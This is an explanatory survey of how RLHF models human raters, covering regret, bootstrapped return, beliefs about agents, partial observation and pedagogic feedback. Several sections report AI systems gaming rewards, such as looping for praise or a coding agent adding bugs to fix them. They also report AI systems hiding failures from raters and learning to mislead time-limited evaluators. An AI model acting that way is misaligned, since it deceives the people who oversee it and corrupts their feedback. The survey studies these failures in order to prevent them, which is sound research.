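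Using these numbers as rewards does surprisingly little harm. The best step from every position scores 0 and any other step loses points, so the robot still walks to the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It also speeds up learning, because each step's score already includes its later consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why RLHF works as well as it does despite a poor model of the rater.

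Estimated advantages are less safe. Suppose every number comes out 1.5 too high, so that a step toward the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. A robot that maximizes its total score can then step forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time, without reaching the goal. A robot that takes the highest-scoring step at each position still reaches the goal, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which step is highest. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the team could predict which would do better from whether going round in a loop earned or lost points and whether the robot was supposed to finish the task.

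The mistake also matters when the environment changes. If a wall blocks the direct route, the shortest detour still earns the highest true reward. But the learned reward is −2 for each step away from the goal and 0 for each step toward it, so the robot scores best by pushing against the wall. The developer wanted the robot to reach the goal, but the learner treated the rater's approval of a particular route as a goal in itself.

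### Separating goals from beliefs about the future

The regret model assumes that the rater knows how best to continue from any position. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often want help from AI precisely where they don't know this. They propose a score called the *bootstrapped return*:

score = partial return + the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come

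The rater's estimate depends on where the clip ends, and it may be wrong. In one example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. In clip A it takes one step toward the left edge of a grid, and in clip B it takes two steps along another route. A rater who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, picks A. If this belief is false, a learner that uses the real map and assumes the regret model infers a large reward at the left edge, because that would make going left a good decision.

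A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions, one for reward and one for the rater's expectations. The rater's mistake about the map goes into the second function as a high expectation at the left edge, and the developer can discard it. The rater's choices can separate the two functions because expectations cancel out when both clips end in the same place, leaving only the rewards collected on the way. A rater who keeps preferring chess clips in which a player captures the queen may care only about winning. The learner should record the capture as something the rater expects to help.

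Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function can express the person's preferences over complete futures, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. The imagined futures can be wrong, but the person must imagine them in the same way for every comparison. The proof also assumes that the person expects the effects of any clip to fade in the long run, which rules out a rater who worries about irreversible damage.

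Bootstrapped return is the safer assumption if the developer doesn't know how raters judge. If they judge by partial return, the learner can set all the expectations to zero and still find the right reward. A learner that assumes partial return can't make a similar adjustment when raters are thinking ahead.

The delivery data do not show which account is right. Bootstrapped return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 1 in that experiment, and the fitted weight of −0.53 on the starting position is about halfway between its 0 and regret's −1. When Knox and colleagues trained on a version of bootstrapped return that used correct expectations, the regret model did at least as well at every dataset size. But their participants had practised on the map they were judging, so the experiment barely tested what happens when beliefs are false.

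### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A rater's expectations also depend on who will be acting. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater prefers it and the trained car follows it imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

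Their rater model keeps the form of the regret model but replaces perfect play with the play the rater expects from the agent. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a further decision worth 1 if the agent gets it right and −1 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks the agent will get it right 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and, at β = 1, picks it 69% of the time. A rater who thinks the agent will get it right 40% of the time values it at −0.2 and picks it 45% of the time. The two raters want the same thing, but a learner that ignores their beliefs will infer different rewards from their choices.

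Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's ideal belief as the one whose labels produce the best agent after training. They prove that if a rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the resulting loss is at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 can cause a loss of up to 10. This bound is a worst case for a simple setting with error-free comparisons of single steps and an agent that follows every comparison.

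The simulations only partly support the theory. An agent crossed a grid with cliffs and made random moves at a fixed rate. The simulated raters assumed either that the agent had perfect control or that it made random moves at some rate.

| Agent's random moves | Average return if raters assume perfect control | Average return if raters assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
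| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Realistic beliefs helped slightly with agents that made more random moves, but hurt when 10% of moves were random. Underestimating a reliable agent reduced return the most. When raters assumed 30% random moves from an agent that made none, its return fell from 7.92 to 1.71.

The team then tested whether beliefs about a car's ability affect real raters. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos, each showing a faster legal drive and a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

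Participants who saw the crash video preferred cautious driving more than those who saw good driving. The effect was small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. A crash video might also make people more nervous about driving in general. Participants who saw it wrote more negative comments about the car's own skills, which suggests that it lowered their opinion of the car, but it could have made them nervous as well.

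All these beliefs concern what the agent will do next. A rater can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* addresses this problem.

### Conversations and half-finished reasoning

The choice between these models of the rater makes little difference when the rater compares two complete answers to a single question, but it matters more in a conversation. Suppose a tenant asks about notice periods without attaching the contract, and the chatbot asks to see it. The tenant has learned nothing yet, but asking for the contract may have been the best decision available.

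Standard training treats each reply as a complete task and ignores later turns. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the learned score measures only immediate reward. If raters judge by regret, the score already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, but the difference matters when a developer wants to add up scores over a whole conversation. Adding them makes sense if they are rewards, but not if they already account for later turns.

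In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to the steps of a written argument. Citing psychological research, they argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with other approaches. They define the regret of a step as the value of the best continuation from that point, minus the value of taking the step and then continuing as the model that produced the text would.

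For example, suppose the best continuation would solve a problem 90% of the time. If the model that wrote the text would solve it 40% of the time after a given step, the regret is 0.5. If a stronger model wrote the same step and would go on to succeed 85% of the time, the regret is 0.05. These figures leave out the full formula's penalty for drifting from the starting model. The idea resembles the one in Dandekar and colleagues, but uses the model's actual ability instead of the rater's guess about it.

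Automatically generated labels have the same problem. Many developers score an intermediate step by having a model finish the solution from there and measuring how often it reaches the right answer. Kim and colleagues note that this score depends on how the reasoning continues, so it isn't a reward for the step alone.

Regret-based Preference Optimization learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. It consistently improved results on tests of mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. These gains are good evidence for the method but weaker evidence about how raters think, since partial return also works well in practice even when raters don't judge by it.

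### Changing the rater to fit the model

A developer can try to make raters behave more like the existing model of them instead of looking for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried three ways to do this, again with a delivery game whose rewards they had taught to participants.

In the first experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it but were not told to use the number. In groups of 39 and 43 people, choices moved significantly toward the quantity they saw, compared with the choices of 42 people who saw no numbers. This shows that people are easy to influence, but the method is no use in practice because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function.

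The second experiment taught one group of ten people to calculate regret and another ten to calculate partial return. Both groups shifted significantly toward the model they had learned. Training in regret led to better reward functions, but training in partial return led to worse ones, which the team attributes to limits on what can be learned from partial return. When people learned the method in the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game, only the partial return training carried over. The team suspects that learning to work out regret tired people, since the regret group rated their focus and ability to follow the method significantly lower than the partial return group. People with no training were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

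The third and easiest approach changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been chance. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes moved choices significantly toward regret. The statistical tests treated each comparison as a separate data point, though each group's comparisons came from only nine or ten people, so these results are probably less certain than they look.

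Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. This is plausible in their experiments, because participants had learned what everything was worth before they compared any clips. It is also plausible for the lottery ticket, because the same person can truthfully say that winning was a good outcome and that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A more specific question therefore makes the answer clearer. The team suggests collecting both kinds of answer, since together they reveal more than either alone.

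The claim is harder to defend when nobody has taught the rater what to value. If someone who cares how a salesperson treats customers learns to judge only by immediate outcomes, their labels will fit the partial return model but leave out part of what they care about. A developer could check for this by asking the same people both questions and seeing whether one reward function explains both sets of answers. If none does, the training may have changed more than the wording of their answers, or one of the rater models may be wrong.

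Changing what raters believe about an agent raises a similar worry, since a developer could hide the agent's failures to get the labels they want. Dandekar and colleagues consider such changes acceptable if the examples shown are representative, and recommend showing raters an unfiltered sample of the agent's current behaviour. But the ideal belief in their theory is about the agent after training, which nobody can show raters while they are still producing the labels.

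## Raters who see or understand only part of what happened

In an early OpenAI experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that these raters believed they were rewarding a grasp. They wanted the right thing but were wrong about what the hand had done. Dandekar and colleagues study a different kind of mistake, about what an agent will be able to do later.

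The problem is common with chatbots. A user who clicks thumbs up often has not seen the web pages the chatbot read or the commands it ran.

### Choosing by what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation, such as a log or a video, and forms a belief about what happened. The belief gives a probability to each course of events that could lie behind the observation. The rater values the observation at the average reward under that belief:

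v(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here o is the observation, s is a possible course of events, B(s | o) is the probability that the rater assigns to s given o, and G(s) is the true total reward of s. The rater's choice between two observations then follows the Bradley-Terry model, with v(o₁) and v(o₂) in place of the true rewards.

Suppose an assistant installs software and a rater judges the result from the log alone. A success is worth 5, a failure reported in the log is worth 0, and a failure left out of the log is worth −1 because the user will discover it later, at a worse moment. Successes and hidden failures both leave the log empty. A rater who sees an empty log thinks success is 80% likely, so they value the result at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8. At β = 1, this rater prefers a hidden failure to a reported one about 98% of the time. A rater who knew what had happened would prefer the hidden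 failure only 27% of the time.

This can happen even if the rater isn't gullible. A rater will value an empty log more than an error message if they think there is more than a one in six chance that the empty log means success.

### How good behaviour looks

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the label as a judgment of what actually happened. From a win rate of 98%, it infers that a hidden failure is 3.8 points better than an open one, when it is really 1 point worse. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if each course of events always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns v(o), up to a constant, which is how good the behaviour looks to the rater rather than how good it is. The same applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

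The table shows how this affects an assistant that succeeds half the time, comparing three ways it could behave. The overestimate is the average amount by which outcomes look better than they are, counting zero for outcomes that don't. The underestimate is the average amount by which they look worse than they are, again counting zero for the rest.

| Behaviour | True average reward | Average as it looks to the rater | Overestimate | Underestimate |
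|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its failures | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hides its failures | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Reports its failures and proves its successes with a long log | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding failures is an example of what Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. A behaviour shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference behaviour if the rater's average overestimate of it is larger and it also looks better to the rater. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

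The long log is an example of *overjustification*, which means reducing the rater's underestimate in a way that lowers true reward. In these figures, reading the long log is assumed to lower the true reward by 0.5 points. If the assistant had no way to hide failures, RLHF would train it to produce the long log instead of the short one, because the rater gives a silent success less credit than it deserves. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

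Their main theorem shows that these are the only two ways for RLHF to go wrong in this setting. Suppose the behaviour that scores highest under RLHF isn't truly best, and a truly best behaviour scores lower. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the highest-scoring one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that each course of events produces a fixed observation, that the rater's choices follow the belief-based model above, and that comparisons are unlimited.

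The proof uses the fact that, for any behaviour, the apparent reward minus the true reward equals the overestimate minus the underestimate. RLHF's choice has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the best behaviour, so this difference is larger for RLHF's choice. It must therefore have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best behaviour.

Making raters more suspicious does not reliably solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant can try to install a second piece of software, and hiding a failure is one point worse than reporting it. If the attempt is worth making, RLHF trains the assistant to hide failures unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a missing log entry means a hidden failure. If the attempt is too likely to fail to be worth making, stopping early looks like a cover-up to a rater that suspicious, so RLHF trains the assistant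 to make the attempt anyway, without hiding a failure.

The gap between apparent and true reward would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves. A rater who knew that the assistant hides every failure and succeeds half the time would value an empty log at 2, the true average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### What known beliefs can recover

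If developers knew what raters believed, they could interpret the labels better. Suppose the developer knows that the rater gives an empty log an 80% chance of success. A label on an empty log is then evidence about a mixture of outcomes:

0.8 × value of success + 0.2 × value of hidden failure = 3.8

The true values of 5 and −1 satisfy this equation, but so do 4 and 3. A developer who settled on 4 and 3 would still train the assistant to hide its failures, and collecting more comparisons between empty logs and error messages would never reveal the mistake.

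Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the total rewards that leaves the expected value of every observation the same. Unlike the constant that comparisons always leave undetermined, these changes can affect which behaviour is best. In one of their examples, some reward functions that fit the labels perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the rater's beliefs does.

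More varied observations can remove the ambiguity. If the rater also sees a log that confirms a success and values it at 5, the value of a hidden failure must be −1 to satisfy the equation. A known change in the rater's beliefs can also remove the ambiguity. If the rater hears that the assistant often fails, and now gives an empty log a 40% chance of success, the log's value drops to 1.4, and only 5 for a success and −1 for a hidden failure fit both equations.

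Lang and colleagues also prove that, when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred rewards, although the multiplier can be large. For example, if the developer knows that a success is worth 5 but assumes that the rater's belief was 75% instead of 80%, the inferred reward for a hidden failure is +0.2 instead of −1. The hidden failure then again looks better than an open one.

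The team tested the approach in two simulated installation tasks with an artificial rater. A learner that ignored the rater's beliefs chose the wrong behaviour in all four settings. A learner that knew the beliefs chose the right behaviour in three, although the team attributes one of those successes to luck because the labels did not determine the answer. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led the assistant to keep hiding failures. Each task had only a handful of possible histories, and the learner received the rater's exact choice probabilities, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't yet provide a usable method.

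### Concepts in place of complete histories

No real rater assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could lie behind a log of several thousand lines. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the concepts that a rater cares about. Each behaviour contains a true amount of each feature, and the rater believes that it contains some amount, which may be different. The rater's values give each feature a number of points:

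true value = Σ true amount × points

rater's score = Σ believed amount × points

The points are the same in both lines, so a learner that knows the believed amounts can work out the points from the scores and apply them to the true amounts. The same approach also covers raters who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone who reads a whole proof and misses the error.

In one example, a rater scores four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The rater never believed that any of the code was vulnerable, so the scores are equally consistent with vulnerabilities being bad, harmless or good. Scoring a fifth piece, whose vulnerability the rater notices, resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the code with the missed vulnerability seems merely valid to the rater and gets 4 points, while the fifth piece seems valid but vulnerable and gets −3. A vulnerability must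 then lower the score by 7 points. A learner that knows what the rater believed can correct the mistaken score from 4 to −3, even though the rater never notices the error.

In general, the scores determine the true values if the real mix of features in every behaviour is a weighted sum of mixes that the rater believed they saw. Knowing something about people's values in advance reduces the number of scores needed. In another example, four stories are enough to find out how much a child likes each of four features, but three are enough if the developer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

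In practice, developers don't know what concepts a rater has or how strongly the rater thought each one was present. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model works if it can express every combination of true values and scores that the rater's concepts allow, and if it leaves no ambiguity. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, because a substitute flexible enough to cover unknown concepts leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct model, and often more.

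They propose building the substitute from large pretrained AI models. Interpretability researchers have found that a simple linear map can turn some of a model's internal activity into concepts that people recognise. Here, the map would have to recover both what a behaviour contains and what a rater would believe after seeing part of it. Developers could check the recovered beliefs by asking raters what they think happened as well as which output they prefer. The proposal is preliminary and untested, and most of the theory assumes that raters can give exact scores instead of choosing between two outputs.

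Sometimes the learner, rather than the rater, lacks information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a chatbot that sees a user's text and clicks but not the user's goals or understanding. Two conversations can look the same at the latest message but call for different rewards. A reward model that keeps a running estimate of what the user wants and understands can tell them apart, but this helps only if the estimate is accurate enough and there is enough preference data.

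### Weighting labels by what the rater knows

A less demanding approach is to estimate how much a rater is likely to know, without modelling what they believe. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's label is likely to match their actual values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models put more weight on factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

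The simplest adjustment of this kind is to assume a lower β for raters who know less. Suppose that half the raters in the installation example know what happened and half see only the log. The informed raters prefer the hidden failure to the open one 27% of the time, and the uninformed raters prefer it 98% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for everyone estimates that a hidden failure is 0.5 points better than an open one. If it assumes β = 0.1 for the uninformed raters, it estimates that a hidden failure is 0.76 points worse, which is close to the truth.

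Weighting labels by knowledge does not work if all the raters are uninformed. A low β describes random mistakes, but these raters make the same mistake nearly every time. A learner that assumes a low β can fit such consistent choices only by inferring an enormous reward gap. At β = 0.1, it would put a hidden failure 38 points above an open one. Developers who use this method therefore need at least some informed labels, or a model of which way ignorance biases choices. Lang and colleagues make the related suggestion of combining many cheap labels from raters who see part of what happened with a few expensive ones from raters who see all of it.

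### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes people's approval a worse guide to correctness. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions, and the evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The researchers then compared the readers' verdicts with answers from people who had no time limit, and the students' verdicts with the results of a much longer set of tests.

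The training signal came from sources other than these time-limited raters. In the question-answering task, one reward model learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and another learned from general comparisons of chatbots. In the programming task, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. The team chose this because people in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program.

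| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column shows how much weaker a label is as evidence after training. Suppose half the programs are correct and raters approve 80% of the correct ones. Approval would raise the probability that a program is correct from 50% to 73% before training, but only to 63% afterwards.

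The raters worked as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of individual raters, depending on the task, so a few easily misled people do not explain the result. Wen and colleagues found that after training, wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and wrong programs were harder to read. When they trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and raters approved wrong outputs far less often than after ordinary training, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

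Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found from the code that the question-answering model received only about the first 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages averaging about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, more than 86% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

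Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with general comparisons. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Their control experiment only partly supports their explanation that the missing text caused the original result. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but changing the model or prompts was enough to stop its accuracy from getting worse.

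In a reply published with the critique, the original team says it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. That is true of many raters. The team adds that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. But the original paper did not mention the withheld passage or the shortened inputs, and it presented its setup as standard practice.

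Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people approved more wrong outputs after training still stands. They question whether this would also happen when the model and the source of its reward have the text they need. This objection applies less to the programming result. About a third of the task descriptions were too long for the model's input limit, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

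## Raters who choose labels in order to teach: recursive models

The rater models so far describe someone who judges an output, perhaps wrongly, and reports the result. But raters usually know that a system will learn from their labels, and a rater who wants to teach it something may choose the label that teaches best, even if another label describes the output better. Similarly, a parent cheers a toddler's first wobbly steps to encourage the child, not to report that the child walked well.

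### Training virtual dogs

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested what people mean by praise and punishment when they teach, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. Participants trained virtual dogs in a three-by-three yard of tiles. Each dog started in the lower left corner and was supposed to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the upper right, staying out of a garden on the four lower-right tiles. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) described these experiments more fully and added several more in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

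In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible move. After each step, they set a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

Suppose an owner praises each correct step on the path, scolds each step into or within the garden, praises the dog for leaving the garden, and gives treats when it enters the house. A dog that walks straight home collects three praises and a treat, or 2.5 points. But a dog can also walk up the path, cut down through the garden and return to the start, collecting four praises and two scoldings for a net gain of 1 point. A dog that wants as many points as possible will therefore go round this loop before going home, or never go home.

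Most participants gave feedback with this flaw. The six-step loop earned 1.20 points on average. The team also asked participants which outcomes they thought a dog would prefer, such as two scoldings followed by four praises or nothing at all. 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop worth repeating, judged either by these answers or by plain reward for walking back and forth on the path. So had 71 of another 80 people, who used scales with only physical or only verbal feedback.

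Teachers might correct the problem as they go along. When 37 people trained a single dog that the team had programmed to improve, the loop still earned 0.67 points after two days of perfect behaviour. In a longer version with 41 people and seven days of perfect behaviour, people slowly reduced their rewards for correct steps. Those rewards stayed positive, but the loop's total no longer differed significantly from zero.

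### What happens when praise is treated as reward

The last set of experiments used dogs that really learned from the feedback. Three versions with 180 people each included four learners that maximised total reward and two that treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted. The evidence-based learners used Bayes' rule:

P(behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(behaviour) × Π P(feedback on each step | behaviour)

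Here ∝ means "proportional to", and Π means the learner multiplies the probabilities for all the steps. If a teacher praises a step, behaviours that include it become more plausible.

People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the evidence-based learners then reliably went into the house. The reward-maximising ones kept collecting praise on the way, and their teachers did not cut back on praise in response. Results were similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog. A simulated teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished mistakes could train all six learners, so the task was not too hard for a reward-maximiser.

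Knox and colleagues found the same kind of endless loop when a learner adds up optimal advantages that are slightly too high. The dog experiments show that ordinary people produce such numbers unprompted. A developer who let users praise each step of a long task and trained an agent to maximise the total praise would risk the same result. For example, a coding agent could introduce bugs to win praise for fixing them.

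Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that people are right to use praise this way. In one of their examples, a student whose mentor praised short, clear sentences keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading the work. A learner would have reason to do this if it had treated the praise as information about good writing, but not if it only wanted praise.

These experiments don't show that teachers choose the most informative feedback they can. In the first one, 15 people roughly followed a rule of rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones, but another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither of the team's models had predicted. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes an experiment by Ho and others that gives stronger evidence of deliberate teaching. In it, 60 people moved through grids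 with coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The second group more often visited several safe colours and went over safe tiles repeatedly, which doesn't help someone reach the goal but does show a watcher which tiles are safe.

### Four levels of reasoning

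Milli and Dragan set out the possible relationships between a person who acts and a learner who watches. A *literal rater* does what is better and ignores the learner. A *literal learner* assumes that the rater is literal. A *pedagogic rater* chooses what will best inform a literal learner, and a *pragmatic learner* assumes that the rater is pedagogic. (Milli and Dragan call this last one a pedagogic robot.) If d is what the rater does and r is a possible reward function, the four are:

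literal rater: P₀(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))

literal learner: L₀(r | d) ∝ P₀(d | r)

pedagogic rater: P₁(d | r) ∝ L₀(r | d)

pragmatic learner: L₁(r | d) ∝ P₁(d | r)

The first line is Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1. The second is Bayes' rule with equal priors. In the third, the rater is more likely to choose an action if it would make the literal learner believe the truth. The rater's probabilities add up to one over the available actions, and the learner's over the reward functions. The last two lines can repeat without end:

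Lₖ(r | d) ∝ Pₖ(d | r)

Pₖ₊₁(d | r) ∝ Lₖ(r | d)

Milli and Dragan illustrate the idea with a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. A literal walker uses grass and pavement equally often if grass is allowed too, and only the pavement if it isn't.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking both possibilities are equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement. That choice has probability 1/2 if grass is allowed and 1 if it isn't, so a literal learner's belief that grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. If the person had walked on the grass, the belief would have risen to 1.

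A pedagogic walker who is allowed on the grass considers how the literal learner will react. The learner would assign probability 1 to the grass being allowed after seeing the walker take the grass, and 1/3 after seeing the walker take the pavement. The walker chooses in proportion to these probabilities, so takes the grass three times in four and the pavement once in four. A pragmatic learner who sees the walker take the pavement therefore puts the chance that grass is allowed at 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1), or 1/5. Another round of the same reasoning lowers this to 1/7.

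| Level | Chance of taking the pavement if grass is allowed | Belief that grass is allowed, after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 (pedagogic rater, pragmatic learner) | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 10 | 1/22 | 1/23 |

The recursion approaches a *fixed point*, where another round changes nothing. There, the walker always takes the grass when it is allowed, so choosing the pavement proves that the grass is not allowed. Milli and Dragan cite a proof that repeating the equations always converges when the possibilities are discrete. Their illustration skips the intermediate steps and gives the pedagogic walker this fixed-point behavior.

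At higher levels, the learner draws a stronger conclusion from the same behavior only because it assumes the person had a reason to act differently. If the person had no such reason, the conclusion is too strong.

### The same reasoning in language

Linguists use almost the same equations to explain how people understand more than a sentence literally states. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) credits this form of the *rational speech act* model to Michael Frank and Noah Goodman (2012). The model begins with a literal listener, who knows only which objects a word fits. A pragmatic speaker tends to choose words that make the literal listener think of the intended object. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to work out which object such a speaker probably meant.

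A speaker wants to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker may use one word, either a colour or a shape, and says "blue". A literal listener gives the two blue objects equal chances. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. If speakers choose words in proportion to the literal listener's chance of getting the object right, they call the circle "blue" a third of the time and the blue square "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore thinks that the speaker meant the blue square with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%.

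The two versions differ at the bottom level. A word's literal meaning comes from the language, while the literal meaning of an action, such as walking on the pavement, comes from a theory of how people act when nobody is learning from them. That theory can be wrong in all the ways a rater model can be wrong, and the higher levels build on it. The basic version for language also gives zero probability to a listener picking an object the word doesn't fit. People sometimes do this, so anyone fitting the model to data has to allow for random errors.

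Speakers also avoid effort. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes a speaker who weighs how informative a message is against the effort of saying it. Similarly, people often give no feedback because it takes effort.

Many systems that learn word meanings start with literal meanings and add pragmatic reasoning only when the system is used. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) also includes recursive pragmatic reasoning during training, because the messages a system learns from may already reflect someone's pragmatic reasoning. The same is true of the labels a reward model learns from when raters were trying to teach.

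### Comparisons and ratings that teach

Ordinary RLHF is a literal learner, because the Bradley-Terry model leaves out what the rater thinks the system already knows and what the rater hopes it will conclude. Reward-rational choice, as Jeon and colleagues first set it out, also leaves these out, as does later work that builds on it, including Metz and colleagues' account of ratings, corrections and written descriptions. Larian and colleagues select the most informative feedback for a learner to see, but their learner still interprets each piece as a literal choice.

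Assuming that the rater is literal makes little difference for a single comparison. In the earlier example of a rater who wants either accuracy or friendliness, seeing the rater pick the accurate answer raised belief in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.77. With one more level of recursion, the same equations raise it to 0.80. The difference is small because the rater has only two labels to choose from, and the literal label is usually the informative one too.

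Raters with more freedom can teach more. Suppose a user either likes draft letters or doesn't, and the chatbot includes one in its reply. A user who doesn't like them never clicks thumbs up, and a literal user who likes them clicks half the time. This is the grass example again, with the missing click in place of the pavement. When no click arrives, the literal learner's belief that the user likes letters falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the pragmatic learner's falls to 1/5. But clicking takes effort. If that effort cuts the odds that a pedagogic user who likes letters will click to a third of what the equations otherwise predict, the user clicks half the time again, and the pragmatic learner should also stop at 1/3. A developer who ignores effort will treat a missing click as stronger evidence of dislike than it is.

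Scales give raters room to exaggerate. A rater might think that a useful answer with one invented citation deserves 3 out of 5, but give it 1 to make sure that the system stops inventing citations. A literal learner concludes that the whole answer was nearly worthless. (Raters may also exaggerate to outvote other raters, which is a different motive.)

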